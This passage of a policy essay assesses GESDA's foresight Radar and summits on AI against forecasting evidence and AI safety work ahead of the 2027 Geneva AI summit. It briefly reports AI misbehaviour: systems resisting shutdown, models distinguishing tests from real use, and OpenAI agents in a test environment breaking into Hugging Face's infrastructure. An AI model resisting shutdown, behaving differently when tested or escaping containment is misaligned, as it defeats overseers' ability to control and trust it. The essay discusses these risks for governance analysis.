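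In March 2025 that length was about an hour. In November 2026, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that public models had reached up to 27 hours on a set of new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would grow tenfold in a year and about 100,000-fold in five years, the shortest of the Radar's horizons. It would then cover tasks that would take one person more than a thousand years of full-time work, and nobody could time a person on such a task. The trend is useful for thinking about next year, but extending it to 2050 would be rash.

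Measurements such as time horizons give forecasters something definite to predict. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts. The general public and superforecasters, who have exceptional records at predicting world events, missed by the most. AI experts did better but still expected too little, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. The superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd had been more bullish than most, but he had predicted that models would score only 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems. They reached 94% by September.

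If GESDA's scientists expected too little, so did other forecasters. Todd can measure how wrong those forecasts were, but anyone scoring the Radar has to decide what counts as "rudimentary" or "deeper". The Radar also gives no probabilities, so readers cannot tell how confident the scientists were in a forecast that proved wrong. GESDA could easily fix some of this. According to GESDA, the survey behind Anticipation Potential already asks researchers when they expect major advances. It could also ask when they expect a defined event, and GESDA could publish the answers with the respondents' confidence.

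Precise forecasts have drawbacks too. A benchmark can't measure much further progress once models score 94% on it, and METR's tasks measure ability in software better than ability in diplomacy or care work. Todd's exercise also covered only 18 months, so it can't show that anyone knows how to forecast AI over 25 years. GESDA's refusal to give probabilities is much easier to defend for 2050 than for 2030.

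Todd's results are mildly encouraging for GESDA's choice of experts, since the specialists beat the generalists. They also support Aebischer's wish in 2021 to include technology companies in the discussion. Some caution is needed, because company leaders have commercial reasons to be optimistic, and any optimistic forecaster will seem skilled during a period of rapid progress.

The yearly cycle is a bigger problem. At the October 2026 summit, Brabeck-Letmathe said that research that used to take years now took months, weeks or even days, La Télé reported. If METR's trend holds, the time horizon grows tenfold between one October and the next, and an annual brief on AI will be out of date for much of the year. Rolling publication could help if GESDA also holds workshops more often and dates the results.

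Other fields suit the Radar's format better. GESDA gives the example of conceiving babies with DNA from three people, which spares them lethal mitochondrial diseases. Researchers began discussing the technique with policymakers and regulators a quarter of a century before the births that GESDA reported in 2025. A 25-year horizon makes sense when laboratory work and regulation take that long. The Radar's breadth also lets GESDA cover effects of AI that AI forecasters seldom consider and that METR's time horizon doesn't measure. In its topic on language, for instance, GESDA says that language models could help preserve threatened languages, or could strengthen the dominant ones and deepen existing inequalities.

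### GESDA's reply

GESDA's answer to most of this is that it sets out "the range of potential futures" in many fields so that diplomats can discuss them early, and does not claim to predict. "Knowing about possible futures should be what enables us to act right," Hengartner said at the launch of the fifth edition, according to GESDA's summit report. By that standard, a forecast that comes true early is not necessarily a failure. A diplomat who had read the 25-year entry on AI in science would at least have come across the idea of AI that develops theories by itself.

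The reply would be more convincing if GESDA kept to it. In the foreword to the same report, Andersen wrote that the Radar had "anticipated conversational AI" in 2021, a year before ChatGPT. That is a claim to have predicted something, which gives people reason to count the Radar's misses as well.

The AI brief in the fifth edition also gives too narrow a range of forecasts. It describes a single line of development for each sub-field, whereas the 2024 edition set out alternative paths for scaling. The brief records disputes about language models and transparency, but none about timing. Some of the scientists may have thought that AI would be solving famous problems within a year or two, and if so, diplomats could not have learned this from the brief.

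## AI governance at the GESDA summits, compared with AI safety work

Diplomats who attend GESDA's annual summit can hear forecasts that the Radar leaves out. In the Radar's fifth edition, GESDA expected AI to assist mathematicians. At the October 2025 summit, the mathematician Minhyong Kim predicted that AI would consistently outperform people within five years at problems that need no entirely new theory, and would generate interesting conjectures within ten (Heilprin, *Second Day 2025 Geneva Science and Diplomacy Anticipation Summit*, 2025). After the AI proofs of 2026, Kim's forecast looks like a better guide than the Radar's wording.

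GESDA also wants its summits to start projects, and few of those have concerned AI.

### AI on the programme

At the first summit, in 2021, Aebischer asked for technology companies to join the discussion of AI, and Salles asked for social scientists. AI still had no theme of its own at the 2024 summit, "The Great Acceleration", which GESDA built around "augmenting" data, humans, ecosystems, and knowledge and diplomacy. In its account of the opening day, GESDA listed six questions for discussion, none of which named AI, on subjects including neurotechnology, archaeology and life deep inside the Earth.

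Patricia Gruber, science and technology adviser to the US Secretary of State, said her job was to look ahead "before we get caught by that ChatGPT moment" again. On the summit's last day, Fernando Espinosa, a Mexican diplomat in Geneva, complained that science and technology had overwhelmed politics and diplomacy, according to GESDA's *Summit ends with new initiatives toward a global audience*. GESDA's answer was the Anticipation Gateway, which combines leadership courses in five cities, an interactive exhibition and an "observatory" that tracks scientific trends. These might help governments prepare for the next such advance, but they include no proposal about AI itself.

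In 2025 GESDA paired AI with quantum technology under the theme "Intelligent Futures". Anna Koivuniemi of Google DeepMind spoke about AlphaFold, the company's system for predicting protein structures. European researchers were using its prediction of a honeybee protein's structure to engineer bees that resist disease. Koivuniemi also discussed whether AI could generate new scientific theories. The recording was among the summit's three most watched, although GESDA's 42 videos drew only 5,994 views in total, an average of about 143 each.

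The same summit discussed military uses of AI. Beatrice Fihn, a disarmament campaigner, joined a discussion of lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. Heilprin reported that Fihn argued diplomats should treat friction as a way to reach a meaningful compromise. One of ten closed workshops covered the weaponisation of emerging technologies. But the new initiatives GESDA announced there concerned quantum computing and brain-computer interfaces, not AI.

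That changed somewhat in October 2026. Andersen said that AI would be "everywhere on the agenda", according to La Télé's *L’IA et les records de vitesse de la science au menu* (2026), and nearly 1,000 people came to the Palexpo exhibition centre over two days. The most concrete item was the first meeting of a network for collaborating on innovation related to the dual uses of AI.

A dual-use technology has both civilian and military uses, or can do harm as easily as good. AI that finds security flaws in software is dual-use because the same list of flaws helps engineers repair them and attackers exploit them. Such technology is hard to control because a ban on the harmful use tends to block the useful one too. A network could help by bringing developers together with military and arms-control experts early enough to agree on safeguards.

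It is unclear whether this one will. La Télé's description would fit either a group that wants to restrain military uses of AI or one that wants to help companies sell to both markets. The 2025 workshop on weaponisation makes the first reading more likely. GESDA does not appear to have published the network's members, aims or results, and no outcome of the meeting was publicly known by early December 2026.

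### Rules, access and rivalry

For the 2026 summit, GESDA asked what rules the world can still agree on as machines become "agents with real power over our lives". It also asked who gets access, but in relation to longevity and neurotechnology. Under a separate heading on disinformation, digital warfare and education, it asked who will have a say in the kind of society that results.

Speakers in 2025 had already shown why these questions are hard to separate. Tatiana Valovaya, director-general of the UN Office at Geneva, said that no international legislation existed for fast-moving fields such as gene editing. She also warned that biased AI data and poor internet access were dividing countries (Heilprin, 2025, *First Day 2025 Geneva Science and Diplomacy Anticipation Summit*). At other sessions, participants noted that one person in three had never used the internet. For a country with poor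 internet access, rules on the most advanced AI may seem less urgent than getting people online, and its government has little reason to support rules that others wrote.

Some countries would rather build their own systems than depend on access to foreign ones. Andrzej Szeptycki, a Polish science official, said Poland would spend €1 billion on AI by 2030, according to Heilprin's *Third Day 2025 Geneva Science and Diplomacy Anticipation Summit* (2025). He wanted language models trained in Polish, partly for quality and partly because foreign models could promote biased narratives.

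GESDA explains this behaviour in the fifth edition's Geopolitics Lens, an analysis of how rivalry between states affects research. For most of the 20th century, governments saw direct military value in only a few fields, such as nuclear physics. They now treat general-purpose AI, quantum technology and synthetic biology as strategic assets too. They restrict exports of computer chips, control data flows and limit the movement of expertise. According to GESDA, universities and laboratories face growing limits on hiring from abroad, and cross-border work has become much harder, especially in AI. China, Brazil and India have responded with programmes to protect themselves from export controls, shortages and the loss of researchers.

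GESDA stresses how this harms science and calls for countries to keep spaces for dialogue open. Some of the controls can also be defended on safety grounds. Training the largest models takes enormous numbers of advanced chips, which few companies can make, so a government that limits chip exports also limits who can build the most dangerous systems. But rival states that stop working together on AI research will find it harder to check each other's safety claims. Whether controls make AI safer depends largely on which of these effects is bigger, and GESDA does not compare them in its summary of the Lens.

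GESDA's philosophers ask instead how global connection, environmental change and technology are altering human relationships. A GESDA workshop in spring 2024 with researchers from 15 disciplines led to a report on this question, "Planetarised Humanity". It predicts networks in which people and AI agents collaborate and change one another, possibly producing "new forms of kinship". Emotional bonds with AI agents could weaken bonds between people and displace traditional communities. Technology might also deepen empathy, and software might help large groups with different values reach consensus.

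In its earlier essay *The Philosophical Lens*, GESDA asked which tasks people might want to keep for themselves, and whether favouring people over artificial agents would be unfair discrimination. These are good questions for a foundation that looks 25 years ahead. But the summary of "Planetarised Humanity" doesn't discuss whether the agents can be trusted. Someone who confides in an AI companion has more to worry about if the developer can quietly change its behaviour, or if the companion pursues a goal that nobody intended.

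### Turning foresight into an institution

GESDA's best evidence that its method works is the Open Quantum Institute, which it launched in 2023. GESDA developed the idea, CERN (the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva) hosts the institute, and the bank UBS supports it. The institute promotes access to quantum computing around the world and develops uses that serve the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. Heilprin reported that Fabiola Gianotti, then CERN's director-general, called it a "quantum diplomacy tool".

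GESDA's scientists identified quantum computing as important before most governments could use it. GESDA then gathered partners, found a host with technical credibility and gave the institute a practical task. Related projects followed. By October 2025, the prize competition that GESDA funds with Google had chosen 20 semi-finalists, and UNESCO had announced a three-year consultation on quantum technology with GESDA as a founding partner.

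GESDA is now repeating the process for brain-computer interfaces. It was in talks with the OECD, the WHO Foundation, Geneva's university hospitals and others about "a coalition of the willing", according to GESDA's *5th Geneva Science and Diplomacy Anticipation Summit concludes three days*. Digital Watch's *Geneva Science and Diplomacy Anticipator* reports that GESDA plans to gradually launch more initiatives like the Open Quantum Institute from July 2026, but it doesn't name their fields.

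The summits have produced an institute, a prize, training and several partnerships, but GESDA lists no agreement between states among their results. The closest thing to a political result came from Swiss diplomats. Alexandre Fasel, Switzerland's state secretary for foreign affairs, said in 2024 that the country had used its seat on the UN Security Council to promote anticipatory science diplomacy. Heilprin reported that the council, under the Swiss presidency that year, recognised a link between scientific progress and peace for the first time. It is hard to tell how much GESDA contributed to that.

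GESDA has no AI equivalent of the Open Quantum Institute. The closest was the International Digital Health and AI Research Collaborative (I-DAIR), which the Indian diplomat Amandeep Gill led from Geneva's Graduate Institute. GESDA organised scientific consultations for it and arranged a review by 15 international experts, according to GESDA's *I-DAIR launches its incubation phase*. I-DAIR later became HealthAI, which works on the regulation of AI in health. GESDA did not lead or host I-DAIR, which covered only one application of AI.

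One explanation is the *Collingridge dilemma*, which GESDA discusses in its essay. People can't easily predict a technology's effects until it is in wide use, and by then they have lost much of their power to change it. GESDA built its quantum institute at the early stage, when few organisations had useful machines and owners gave up little by sharing them. Today's chatbots had passed that stage by about the time of the second Radar. But AI that does research on its own is still developing, and GESDA could have built something around that.

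Geneva also has many other organisations working on AI governance. For example, the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) has a centre there on AI, peace and security, which covers autonomous weapons, dual use, and testing and evaluation. GESDA will need to show what its new network adds to this work.

### What the Radar says about safety

In the fifth edition's AI brief, GESDA calls safety and alignment "paramount". It expects developers to start building ethical and safety constraints into the architecture of AI systems within five years, but doesn't explain what these constraints would look like or how anyone would know whether they worked.

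GESDA's timeline is more worrying than its vagueness. It expects practical alignment mechanisms for generative AI in ten years, and expects models aligned with human values to become standard only in 25 years. Yet it says powerful AI is "already here". If both are right, people will use powerful systems for 25 years before reliable alignment is normal. That would be one of the most important forecasts in the Radar, but GESDA does not discuss it.

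A passage on robots is the closest GESDA comes to discussing loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. The passage advises against reinforcement learning that rewards "pure survival". Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding certain outcomes, so a system rewarded for surviving might learn to resist being switched off. The advice is sound but doesn't go far enough. Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that a system pursuing almost any goal has a reason to stay on. A robot whose only task is to deliver medicine can't deliver it once switched off, so a sufficiently capable robot might avoid being switched off even if it was never rewarded for surviving.

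GESDA records one dispute that matters a great deal for safety. Some researchers want AI systems to reason and plan in forms that people can translate into words or symbols, so that the reasoning stays transparent, but others disagree. If systems don't reason in such forms, developers may find it much harder to notice a system planning something they don't want.

On misuse, the brief goes little beyond misinformation. It has nothing on evaluation, the testing of models for dangerous abilities or behaviour.

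The second *International AI Safety Report* (February 2026) is far more detailed on all three subjects. More than 100 experts contributed, led by the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio. They divided the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and effects on society as a whole. Malicious use includes cyberattacks and help with biological weapons, and malfunctions include loss of control. The experts also described an "evaluation gap", meaning that a model's results in tests before release do not reliably predict how it will behave afterwards, partly because some models can distinguish tests from real use.

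GESDA's brief is one of about forty, so it would be unfair to expect the same depth from it. But it covers "self-aware" robots in 2050, and it could reasonably have included a few paragraphs on how people test AI today.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is a more direct comparison because, like GESDA, it brings scientists together to give governments a common body of evidence. The panel presented its first report in Geneva in July 2026, at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and warned that safeguards could not keep pace with AI's growing capabilities, according to IISD, a think tank that covers UN meetings. Secretary-General António Guterres set out four priorities there: safety, red lines, capacity and transparency. GESDA has not proposed red lines for AI, but they are a possible answer to its question about which rules states can still agree on, since countries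 may accept a short list of prohibitions more readily than a full set of regulations.

Safety work can also be much narrower, as when METR reviewed a single developer's safety claims in Anthropic's risk report in October 2026. A government can learn from such a review whether a particular company has good evidence for its claims, which nobody could learn from a general statement that safety is paramount. However, a company can decide how much an outside reviewer sees.

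### The road to June 2027

Switzerland will host the fifth international summit on AI governance at Palexpo on 21 and 22 June 2027. The theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", and the government wants to promote AI as a driver of prosperity while ensuring that it is used responsibly and safely, according to *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) by BAKOM, the Swiss communications office. The government expects the event to cost nearly 6 million francs and has barred sponsors from influencing its agenda or political results, according to ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026).

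Neither source mentions a formal role for GESDA, and the environment and communications ministry leads the preparations. The links are informal. Gianotti, the government's delegate for the event, ran CERN when it became the host of the Open Quantum Institute and of three GESDA summits, and Andersen connected the 2026 GESDA agenda to the event. Switzerland's aims also sound like GESDA's. Albert Rösti, the responsible minister, wants developing countries to take part and better connections between rule-making, science and practical use, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026).

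Daniel Stauffacher wants Switzerland to concentrate on the worst risks of AI. He founded ICT4Peace, a Swiss foundation that works on technology and international security. On 14 September 2026 he published an article in the NZZ under a headline declaring that Switzerland's hour had come on the extreme risks of AI. ICT4Peace's *Geneva 2027 AI Summit* presents the article as part of the foundation's work towards the summit. In a later article for *Le Temps*, Stauffacher pointed out that OpenAI agents undergoing tests in a closed environment had broken into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. In November he gave a keynote on the subject at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, China. Five members of the lower house of the Swiss parliament have also asked for more than non-binding declarations from the summit, La Télé reported.

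The Hugging Face incident is a strong argument for Stauffacher's priorities. Containment failed at a leading company, and GESDA's AI brief does not prepare a diplomat to understand that kind of event. A two-day summit can't deal properly with every effect of AI, and Switzerland may not host another one soon.

There is still a good case for GESDA's broader role. Governments that see AI mainly as a means of development may stay away from a meeting about catastrophic risk, and rules made without them would be weaker. GESDA has no AI model to sell, and it can bring together people who rarely meet. An adviser to the US Secretary of State and a Google DeepMind executive have spoken at its summits, and it has worked with Chinese scientific institutions. Some risks also involve both AI safety and other fields, such as those from software that adjusts a patient's mood through a brain implant.

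Neutrality is a weakness when it keeps the discussion general. GESDA could stay neutral and still invite an AI company and an outside evaluator to explain to diplomats how they test safety claims. The diplomats would then have to consider what evidence they would accept from a company. The Swiss government is encouraging preparatory events before June 2027, and the dual-use network could hold one if GESDA first explains the network's purpose.
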